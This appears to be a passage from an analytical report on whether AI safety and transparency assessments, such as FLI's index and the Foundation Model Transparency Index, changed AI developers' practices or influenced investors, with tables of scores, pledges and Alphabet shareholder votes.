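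Comparing companies before and after a gap between editions rarely shows whether an assessment influenced them, because other things change too. In 2025, Ranking Digital Rights published its first index of big technology companies in three years and found that they had stagnated or even retreated from transparency. They may have relaxed because nobody was ranking them, but the largest fall it reported, from first place to seventh, was that of X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought since the previous index.

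Most accounts of what AI assessments have achieved come from the assessors, who need to show funders that their work matters. Assessors also hear more from the companies that respond than from those that don't. RDR had the same incentives, but one of its funders insisted on an evaluation with interviews by an outside researcher. A funder of AI assessments could require a similar evaluation at modest cost.

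An assessment's influence is easier to test on audiences other than the companies. The United States alone has more than 7,000 state legislators, and an assessor could offer briefings to a random half of those on relevant committees, then compare which bills they sponsor. The experiment would need many participants. Hjort and colleagues' main estimate used answers from about 1,500 municipalities. With 150, and everything else the same, the standard error would grow by a factor of √10, from 5.3 to about 17 points, and even an effect of 30 points could be due to chance. Job-seekers would be even easier to study because there are so many of them.

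### A four-part test

Until someone runs such studies, readers will mostly meet individual claims that an assessment changed something. Four questions help in judging them:

1. **Timing:** did the decision come after the decision-maker could have known the result, and soon enough for the result to be a plausible cause? A policy that was already in draft before the grades came out fails here.
2. **Specificity:** does the change match what the assessor criticised or recommended? A company that adopts an indicator's unusual wording is more convincing than one that "strengthens its approach to safety".
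3. **Named decision-maker:** who made the decision, and has that person or organisation said why? An account from the company is better than one from the assessor, particularly if it would be embarrassing to admit.
4. **Rival explanations:** what else could have caused the change, and did similar companies that faced the same laws and news, but not the assessment, change too?

The table applies these questions to three claims. The first is that the face-recognition audit led Microsoft to improve its software. The second is RDR's statement that a shareholder proposal it supported at Alphabet "helped inform" the decision to end FLoC, Google's plan for targeting ads at groups of people with similar browsing habits. The third is Max Tegmark's July 2026 claim that FLI's survey was already affecting discussions inside AI companies.

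| | Microsoft and the audit | Alphabet and FLoC | AI companies and FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | New version 189 days after the researchers sent the results | RDR gives no dates | Fits: the survey went out three months earlier |
| Specificity | Largest gains for the group the audit had highlighted | One named project, but no link to a particular finding | No change described |
| Named decision-maker | Microsoft explained its changes in a blog post | Alphabet, but no statement from the company | None |
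| Rival explanations | Partly tested, with two other companies | Not addressed; privacy groups and rival browser makers also opposed FLoC | Not addressed; new laws were approaching |

Microsoft's case is strong on the first three questions and reasonable on the fourth. RDR's claim about Alphabet may be true, but a sceptic could explain the same decision without mentioning the shareholders. Nobody can really test Tegmark's claim yet, because he doesn't say what any company did differently. If a company published the minutes of such a discussion, or an employee described a policy that came out of it, the claim could quickly become better supported.

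Rival explanations deserve the most weight of the four parts of the test. A new law can come at the right time, require the same specific policy that an assessor called for, and give a named executive good reason to adopt it. A claim that the assessment caused the change can therefore pass the first three parts and still be wrong.

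## Have AI developers changed their practices after being assessed?

AI developers have changed what they publish after being assessed, but examples of developers running their businesses more safely because of a grade are much harder to find. Four leading companies weakened one of their most important promises, to pause development in the face of danger, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was grading them.

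### The rise in disclosure in 2024

The strongest case for influence comes from the transparency index, on which developers' average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point, but it relied on reports that developers wrote about their own practices, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched for public documents themselves. They asked 19 developers for reports, and 14 agreed.

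The new format let companies disclose information they had never published. On average, each company did so on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, so the new disclosures account for roughly two thirds of the rise. The rest may have come from documents the researchers had missed in 2023, material companies published between the two assessments, or the different mix of companies and models.

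Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model during the process. The companies were answering the researchers' questions in the researchers' format, so it is very unlikely that they would otherwise have released the same facts at the same time. This is among the clearest examples of influence in this field. Still, the index was not the only pressure on them. Some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency, and voluntary codes from the White House and the G7 also called for transparency reports.

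Other score increases are less meaningful than they seem. The average score for data labour, which covers the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. The other 11 averaged 36%, and only one of them, Stability AI, disclosed what it paid. OpenAI gained one point for its only new disclosure, that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

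### Companies graded before did no better

If the 2023 grades had changed how companies behave, the companies that received them should have scored higher than the newcomers in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison, borrowing the idea from the face-recognition audit. The eight developers graded in 2023 had gained 19 points on average, reaching about 58, while the six newcomers averaged 57.5 the first time they were graded.

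Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from asking companies for reports, which both groups wrote, and very little from the grades given six months earlier. The comparison has weaknesses. The newcomers could read the 2023 indicators and results before writing their reports, so the first edition may have influenced them too. Four of the six also released their models openly, and open developers tend to score higher. All 14 had volunteered, while Cohere and Inflection, which the researchers had graded in 2023, declined to take part.

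Companies also responded very differently to the same request. OpenAI, Meta and AI21 Labs are easiest to compare over time, because the researchers scored each on the same model in both editions. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one.

The developers gave several reasons for withholding information. Some feared lawsuits over their training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others did not have the information, or could not easily get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve its release. An index can do very little about a copyright suit, but it can probably help most with getting approvals, since an outside deadline gives an employee a reason to collect them.

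### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

In 2025 the average score fell to 41, and Stanford HAI said companies had become less transparent. The table lists the nine developers that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
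| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | n/a | 55 | 49 |
| Average of the six scored every year | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Published average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The published average fell by 17 points, but the average for these nine companies fell by only six. Most of the published fall therefore came from a change in which companies the index covered. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

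Even the six-point fall reflects several causes. The indicators were new and sometimes stricter, so a company could lose points while disclosing as much as before. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, so the researchers had to work from public documents. The researchers' reports scored about half as much as the companies' own. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

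The companies that refused to write reports may simply have been more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on inherently public facts, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group does seem less open, but this gap is much smaller than the one in the full scores, so the format probably matters too.

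Some developers stopped disclosing information they had previously published, so a change of scoring method cannot explain all of the decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose which behaviours it restricts in the model, though it had for Llama 2. Wan and colleagues link these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, in which companies treat details of their models as a competitive advantage.

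Companies also became less willing to take part, writing 14 reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. One company that refused said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

IBM's score, by contrast, rose by 31 points, and almost all its answers followed the format of the examples that the researchers had added to their template that year. This is strong evidence that IBM was responding to the index. IBM also had commercial reasons to do well, since it sells to businesses and advertises its models as trustworthy. But its answers contained real information, such as an estimate that its Granite 3 8B model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

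Security is another example. The study of White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected model weights by the end of 2024. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say that the index led some of them to do so. The two studies covered different companies, so the proportions are not strictly comparable. But a company that published its security measures in response to the index could have published them earlier.

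### Why the biggest developers end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, well below IBM but well above xAI and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

The history of the scores partly supports the idea that companies care only about staying off the bottom. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points, the lowest score in the index's history. It gained 29 points the next year and then stopped improving. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. But some of the movement may be extreme scores moving back towards the average.

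The five companies may also score alike because they have similar secrets to protect and similar resources. They disclosed less than other developers about what goes into their models, but scored slightly better on matters such as usage policies, which a large legal department can write without revealing anything about the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates their disclosures, and Meta's pattern of answers differs from that of the other four.

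If the researchers' explanation is right, a ranking can get low-ranked companies to improve, but they need another incentive to reach the top. Customers may provide one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have a reason to ask how it was made.

### Who answers FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has had more success than the Stanford-led group in getting companies to take part. For its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only two companies gave substantial answers to the survey. Three others pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project.

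| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public material only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Public material only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public material only | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
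| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |
| Answered | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies, and his only evidence was participation. Participation has grown since 2024, but the number of companies taking part stayed the same between December 2025 and July 2026 because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. The share taking part fell from 63% to 56% over that period.

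FLI has also made taking part easier by cutting its survey from 85 questions in the first round to 34 in the second. Companies already had a small incentive to respond in 2024, when a company that did not engage lost one grade step in one of the six domains, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05 to 0.07 points.

If the survey led to discussions that mattered, the companies that answered it should have changed more than the others, but the record is mixed. Z.ai has answered every survey, but by July 2026 it still had neither a published safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy. xAI answered three times and published a framework during that period, but no whistleblowing policy. Anthropic fits Tegmark's claim best. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with completing the survey for the first time, sharing details of its whistleblowing policy and promising a public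 version soon. Anthropic had published the policy by July 2026.

But the survey was only one of many things companies had to discuss in mid-2026. Alongside Tegmark's remark, Axios suggested that the attention around Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could itself change safety practices.

### Did companies follow FLI's advice?

Readers can compare FLI's recommendations to a company in one edition with the company's record in the next. The table covers advice from the two 2025 editions that was clear enough to check.

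| Advice | Company | Record in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic | Published |
| Same | Google DeepMind, Meta | Shared details or published related material, but not the full policy |
| Same | xAI | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework (July 2025) | xAI | Published a fuller version by December 2025, with serious gaps |
| Publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Not published |
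| Complete the survey (December 2025) | Meta | Completed |
| Same | DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not completed |
| Make danger thresholds measurable (December 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | FLI repeated the advice |

In July 2025, FLI urged four companies to publish a whistleblowing policy and three to publish or improve a framework. A year later, companies had acted on two of these seven recommendations, and xAI had only partly acted on the one it received. They acted even less on advice that might restrict what they can release. For example, none of the three leading companies had adopted thresholds that satisfied FLI. A measurable threshold makes it harder for a company to argue that its new model is still safe.

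Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the closest match between an assessment's advice and a developer's later action. FLI's advice was specific, Anthropic discussed the policy in its answers to FLI's survey, and it published the policy within a year. New state laws covering whistleblowers gave Anthropic another reason to publish. The laws don't fully explain the decision, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced much the same rules and did not publish their policies. But Anthropic was already more supportive of this kind of regulation than its competitors and might have published without FLI's advice. FLI's pressure plausibly led Anthropic to publish sooner, and a dated internal document or a statement from Anthropic could settle whether it did.

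OpenAI had published its policy earlier, but journalists deserve more credit for that than assessors do. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI published it only after media reports revealed the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. FLI then held up the policy as the standard for other companies, which shows how a press scandal at one developer can lead to an indicator used to assess all of them.

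Meta's revised safety framework earned it a better grade from FLI in July 2026, but the changes did not closely match FLI's earlier advice. In July 2025, FLI's recommendations to Meta did not mention the framework. In December, FLI wanted Meta to set up oversight bodies with real power and clarify who decides whether to release a model. The revised framework instead had more detail on identifying risks and on how they could lead to harm, areas FLI had not singled out. Reviewers still criticised its main weakness, which was that it gave the board no power over deployment.

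The approaching legal deadlines explain the new frameworks better than the grades do. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition had published or updated frameworks. All five are American-owned, and FLI attributed the updates partly to new US state laws. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had also received grades but had no frameworks. If grades alone were enough, at least one of these three should have published one. Mistral fits the legal explanation less well, because it faces European rules and had no framework either.

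Promises to governments are another explanation for the changes. All six companies in FLI's first edition had pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to write safety frameworks, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one by that December. xAI and Meta were therefore already due to publish a framework before FLI graded them. FLI may have helped by reminding people of the pledges, although that has not worked with Z.ai.

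### The weakened pause pledges

In the second part of the Seoul pledge, companies promised to set out the conditions under which they would pause development if they could not manage the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped this promise.

Anthropic made its change in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, and one of its reviewers thought all the developers' frameworks showed the same attitude.

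There is a serious argument for these conditions. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may get equally dangerous models from companies with weaker safeguards, and the careful company loses its influence over the industry. But every company can make the same argument. If each waits for the others to pause first, none will pause, even though they have all kept their promises.

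Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind say they would support a coordinated pause. It would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. FLI notes that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

FLI's grades did little to discourage the retreat. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, even though a reviewer criticised its retreat in the same edition. Reviewers valued the new version's detailed definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review, evidently enough to outweigh the lost promise. FLI's first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses, but later editions did not. Even if the reviewers had marked Anthropic's framework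 a full letter lower, the company's overall score would have fallen only from 2.66 to about 2.49, and it would still have come first with a C+. A frontier developer that pauses could lose its lead, so a penalty this small was unlikely to change the decision.

High grades have not kept companies from dropping other good practices either. In July 2025, FLI praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk and for not training its models on users' data. By December, Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment and had begun training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67.

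Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similarly all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. FLI included an indicator for military use in its first edition, dropped it from both 2025 editions and restored it in 2026, so for much of this period companies had no military-use indicator to lose marks on. Nobody knows whether keeping it would have changed their decisions, given the value of defence contracts.

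A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean weaker practice. If Anthropic would never have paused on its own, the old policy made the company look safer than it was, and the new one describes it more accurately. If it would have paused, the change removed a real safeguard. The wording of the policies doesn't show which is true, and this would only have become clear when a model reached the limit.

### Better documents without safer practice

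A company can raise its grade by writing down what it already does, by adopting a policy that it then ignores, or by changing how it works. Only the last of these reduces risk directly. Written rules still have some value, because employees and regulators can hold the company to them.

Gaming an assessment means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Companies can do this without lying, by starting with the easiest items. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers in the transparency index described the risks of their models, but only five disclosed an evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four disclosed an evaluation of deliberate misuse. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies can treat transparency as a game and use it to distract from harder questions about their conduct.

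Answers can also become longer without becoming more useful. Google told the transparency researchers that it did not disclose the information they wanted for 30 of the 100 indicators. It sometimes gave a reason, such as that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Anthropic's report repeats the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. The researchers gave no points for such refusals, but a reader who sees only a long report could easily mistake them for openness.

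xAI is the clearest case of a document that improved more than the company did. In December 2025, FLI credited it with a formal safety framework that included numerical thresholds. By July 2026, reviewers had found that nothing in the framework connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Its overall grade fell from a D to an F. FLI's reviewers were not fooled for long, partly because they looked at incidents as well as documents.

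Whistleblowing policies have a similar gap. The better ones give employees several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on what happens after a report, such as standards for investigating it and checks on whether the system works. Cumming made this point more generally for FLI in December 2025, attributing companies' shortcomings mainly to uneven depth and quality in how they carry out their commitments.

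Better evidence would have to come from decisions that disadvantaged the company making them. For a safety framework, the most convincing evidence would be a record of a company delaying a model's release after it crossed a threshold, with dated test results and the name of the person who made the decision. If a framework has never delayed or changed anything, outsiders need the test results to tell whether it is working as intended, because no model has come close to its limits, or has no effect on the company's decisions.

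An assessor can tell whether outside tests could have prevented harm inside a company just by comparing when testing ended with when employees began using the model. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testing had finished only after broad internal use.

A company could publish how many whistleblowing reports it received, how long it took to investigate them and how often it changed something as a result. The number of reports alone is ambiguous, since it may rise because more goes wrong or because employees trust the system more. Anonymous staff surveys before and after the whistleblowing policy came out would help separate the two, as would a count of retaliation complaints.

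Assessors can also make gaming harder by checking some practices without telling companies in advance. The face-recognition researchers kept their test photographs private for this reason. An AI assessor could publish most of its indicators in advance but hold back a few related ones until it has collected the evidence. A company that improved only on the published indicators was probably working towards the score, while improvement on both sets is more likely to be real. However, companies cannot act on advice they have not seen, so most indicators would have to stay public.

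## Do investors use the assessments when they fund, price or vote?

There is very little public evidence that investors use developer assessments. Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted on several AI proposals in June 2026. The groups behind three of the most relevant proposals cited surveys, lawsuits, news reports and tests of Google's models, but no developer assessment. Some investors use a similar ranking of internet companies, so assessors of AI developers could plausibly reach investors too.

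### Three ways to put pressure on a developer

Investors can fund a company or refuse to. By trading its shares or debt, they also change the price, which affects how cheaply the company can raise money later and how much its employees' shares are worth. Shareholders can vote at annual meetings and privately ask managers for changes. How well each of these works depends on who owns the developer.

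| | Private developer, such as Mistral | Part of a long-listed company, such as Google DeepMind | Company going public, such as SpaceX (owner of xAI) or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | Investors can set conditions before they pay | Most buyers get their shares from other investors, so the company receives nothing | Investors can stay out of the offering |
| Price | Changes only when the company raises money | Changes daily, but reflects the whole group's business | Outsiders help to set it for the first time |
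| Votes and talks | Large investors can talk to managers and may have a board seat | Annual votes, plus private talks | Votes begin after listing, often with the founders in control |

A safety grade probably has its best chance of influencing investors when a company goes public, because the company is asking the public for money and has to disclose its risks.

### The votes at Alphabet

Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals. The table shows the four that were explicitly about AI and one on data privacy that also concerned AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) gives the results and estimates how shareholders voted when insiders' special shares are excluded.

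| Proposal | What it asked for | Support | Estimated support without insiders' special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 11 | A report on gaps in the oversight of customers' data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| 12 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| 13 | An outside assessment of how to reduce AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
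| 14 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data to build AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |

The special shares carry ten votes each. They make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but 58.9% of the votes, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of them. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on each proposal, of which about 8.36 billion came from the special shares if their owners all voted. That left 4.01 billion for everyone else:

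highest possible support without insiders = 4.01 / 12.37 = 32.4%

Outside shareholders would therefore have lost by two to one even if they had voted unanimously. The most popular of the ten proposals, to give every share one vote, got 31.1%, close to the maximum of about a third that outside shareholders could have provided.

The same figures give the estimates in the last column. Proposal 13 received 1.146 billion votes, and 1.146 / 4.01 is 28.6%. This assumes that holders of the special shares cast all their votes against the proposal. If they withheld some votes, or cast some in favour, outside support was lower, so these estimates are upper limits.

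Insiders' votes don't fully explain the low support. At most 11.5% of outside votes backed Proposal 12, the one closest to what the assessors measure, since they also look at who oversees AI risk. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution (*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). That may be why so few supported Proposal 12. Investors may also have worried that audit committees already have too much to do.

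NLPC, the conservative advocacy group that filed Proposal 14, reports that a similar proposal got 36% of the vote at Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft has no special shares for founders, so this result is a rough check on the estimates. It is close to the 37.6% estimated for Alphabet's outside shareholders.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed Proposal 11 against the advice of Alphabet's board. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, explains that the proposal's supporters were mainly concerned about how governments use Google's cloud and AI services, including under a contract with Israel. The fund's backing is good evidence that large investors will challenge Alphabet on AI, but it has no obvious connection to a safety grade.

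### What the proponents cited

SHARE, a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, filed Proposal 12 for a church pension plan. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), SHARE cites a Glass Lewis survey in which almost half of the American investors who responded wanted companies to write board oversight of AI into their governing documents. It also cites the consultancy EY, guidance from a US standards agency, and the committee charters of Microsoft, Meta and Accenture. It does not mention that SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 12% for risk governance, the third-lowest score of twelve companies.

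For Proposal 13, Vancity Investment Management and the nonprofit Open MIC relied on tests of models. Their *Preventing Material Risks from AI-generated Misinformation* uses a factual accuracy test from Google's own researchers, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%. They also asked Gemini how often it was wrong, even though they considered it an unreliable source.

The footnotes to Proposal 14, in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, mostly link to news stories. They include a Stanford article on privacy but not the Stanford-led transparency index, even though the index covers training data.

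There are sensible reasons to leave the grades out. SHARE was arguing about human rights, while SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) concentrate on severe risks. A ranking can also help the company under criticism. Google DeepMind came third of nine in FLI's index, and Alphabet could have used that in its defence. Vancity and Open MIC faced this problem with their accuracy test. Gemini's 69% was the best score of any model, so they had to argue that it was still too low.

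Some investors want outside assessments. Anima, an Italian fund manager, declared its support for Proposal 13 because an independent assessment would let shareholders judge whether Alphabet's measures work and find any gaps, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*. Investors like Anima might welcome assessments that cover misinformation in depth.

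### A change that came before the vote

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits Proposal 12 with influencing the company. Alphabet created a committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, then cited the committee as a reason to vote against the proposal.

SHARE's account makes it unlikely that the proposal led to the new committee. The better explanation is that Alphabet had agreed to reorganise its oversight to settle a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the board of allowing anticompetitive behaviour. The same reorganisation removed human and civil rights from the audit committee's charter, which was one of SHARE's reasons for the proposal. The vote did lead Alphabet, in opposing the proposal, to explain for the first time since the reorganisation which parts of the board oversee AI.

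### Support has fallen since 2024

Glass Lewis reports that average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. If the assessments were persuading many shareholders, support might have risen as more assessments came out.

The mix of proposals changed over those years, so the averages exaggerate the loss of interest in any one topic. But independent support for misinformation proposals at Alphabet also fell, from 45.7% in 2024, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), to an estimated 28.6% in 2026. Open MIC was campaigning for the 2024 proposal, and its method may differ slightly from the one behind the 2026 estimate.

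None of this means that the assessments put shareholders off. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) describes a general decline in support for environmental and social proposals at American companies, and finds that most AI proposals held up somewhat better than the rest. An assessment could have slowed the decline without anyone noticing, but it clearly did not reverse it.

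### Low grades have not kept money away

The table sets the July 2026 grades beside some of the year's largest funding plans.

| Developer | FLI grade | Money raised or sought in 2026 | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | $65 billion from private investors | $965 billion |
| Google DeepMind | C | $80 billion, planned by Google for AI | About $4.4 trillion (Alphabet) |
| xAI | F | $75 billion from SpaceX's stock market listing | More than $1 trillion (SpaceX, before listing) |

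Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* gives the figures for Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes Google's plan. Anthropic and SpaceX raised their money before the July grades came out. At that point, Anthropic already had a C+ and xAI had a D.

xAI's low grade did not stop its owner, SpaceX, from raising the full $75 billion it had reportedly hoped for. But investors were buying a rocket and satellite company as well as an AI developer. According to Fortune (2026), three fifths of SpaceX's revenue comes from its Starlink satellite network and only about a fifth from AI. An investor who fully agreed with FLI's criticism could still have bought the shares for its satellite business.

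Even if the best-graded companies had raised the most money, that would not show that grades influenced investors. Axios attributes Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, which would attract investors whatever its grade. Money can also improve a grade, since a rich company can afford more safety researchers and the lawyers to write its policies. A researcher would need to compare what the same investor offered before and after seeing a grade to learn whether grades matter.

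Any one investor also has little leverage at the moment from threatening to withhold funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A company with that much money left can easily do without an investor who insists on a stricter safety framework.

Axios expects most large institutions to buy shares in all the big AI companies rather than try to pick a winner. Such investors will not drop a company because it got a D in a safety assessment. They may still have reason to care about safety, because they own a bit of almost everything. If one developer's model caused a major cyberattack, they would lose money on the banks and airlines in their portfolios as well as on the developer. For them, voting and private talks with the companies make more sense than selling.

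### Why a grade may not move the price

In principle, poor safety should make a company's shares cheaper, because it raises the chance of lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The effect may be very small, though. Suppose an investor decides after reading an assessment that the chance of a $10 billion loss is 10% and not 5%:

fall in value = (0.10 - 0.05) × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

A $500 million loss is 0.05% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. A larger loss would matter more, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. The share price therefore doesn't reflect much of the harm that assessors worry about most.

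Researchers often test for such effects with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of an announcement with the movement expected from the market as a whole. The effect of an AI grade would be hard to detect this way. If Alphabet's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a single day's change would have to be about 3% (1.96 × 1.5%), or around $130 billion, to stand out from the noise. Averaging over four editions of an index would halve that threshold to $65 billion, which is still far more than a grade is likely to be worth.

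Assessments also contain less news than a surprise profit warning does, because a careful investor could have read most of the evidence already.

### What the companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe its risks in a prospectus called an S-1. Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

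Anthropic's IPO filing is long, but Mowshowitz, who has read it closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger and what it is willing to pay for safety. The ten points he considers most important include Anthropic's plans for embedded evaluators, but none is about a grade from an outside assessor. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues for a second prospectus to cover them. Safety assessments of AI developers already provide some of what that prospectus would, although no law requires companies to help with them.

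SpaceX's prospectus, published in May, named the EU's AI Act and the AI laws of California and New York among the risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that SpaceX also disclosed an Irish investigation as an example of regulators' inquiries. The newspaper linked the investigation to worldwide scrutiny of sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. An investor could therefore learn about one of xAI's worst problems from its owner, without needing a grade from a safety assessment.

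Anyone can quickly test whether the companies see a bad grade as a financial risk by searching the two documents for the names of FLI, SaferAI and the transparency index. A mention would be evidence only of uptake, because lawyers put long lists of possible problems into a prospectus so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look in the prospectus for safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, all of which FLI examines. An analyst could use FLI's index as a checklist. But the article also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow down products or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models. An investor with that concern might read a high safety grade as a warning about profits.

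### A warning about xAI

The most direct attempt to raise AI safety with investors came in May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus. Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and other groups wrote to investors about what they called the "unpriced risks" of xAI. JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks* quotes their argument that investors "need more information to reasonably price" SpaceX's AI business.

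According to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn*, the letter said that xAI had not kept up with standard practices such as publishing a detailed framework for the risk of cyberattacks. It also described incidents involving Grok and cited a press report that only "two or three" people at xAI worked on safety. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board". Two months later, FLI's panel gave xAI an F, which fits this view, but the two judgements are not fully independent because the panel included the founder of Encode, one of the groups that signed the letter.

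The letter asked SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety plan. The answer would be more useful to an investor than a letter grade because it affects how much SpaceX will have to spend. Guidelight also wants to produce assessments that investors can easily understand, so it would compete with FLI.

The listing went ahead in June and raised the full amount. Four days later, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out important details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026).

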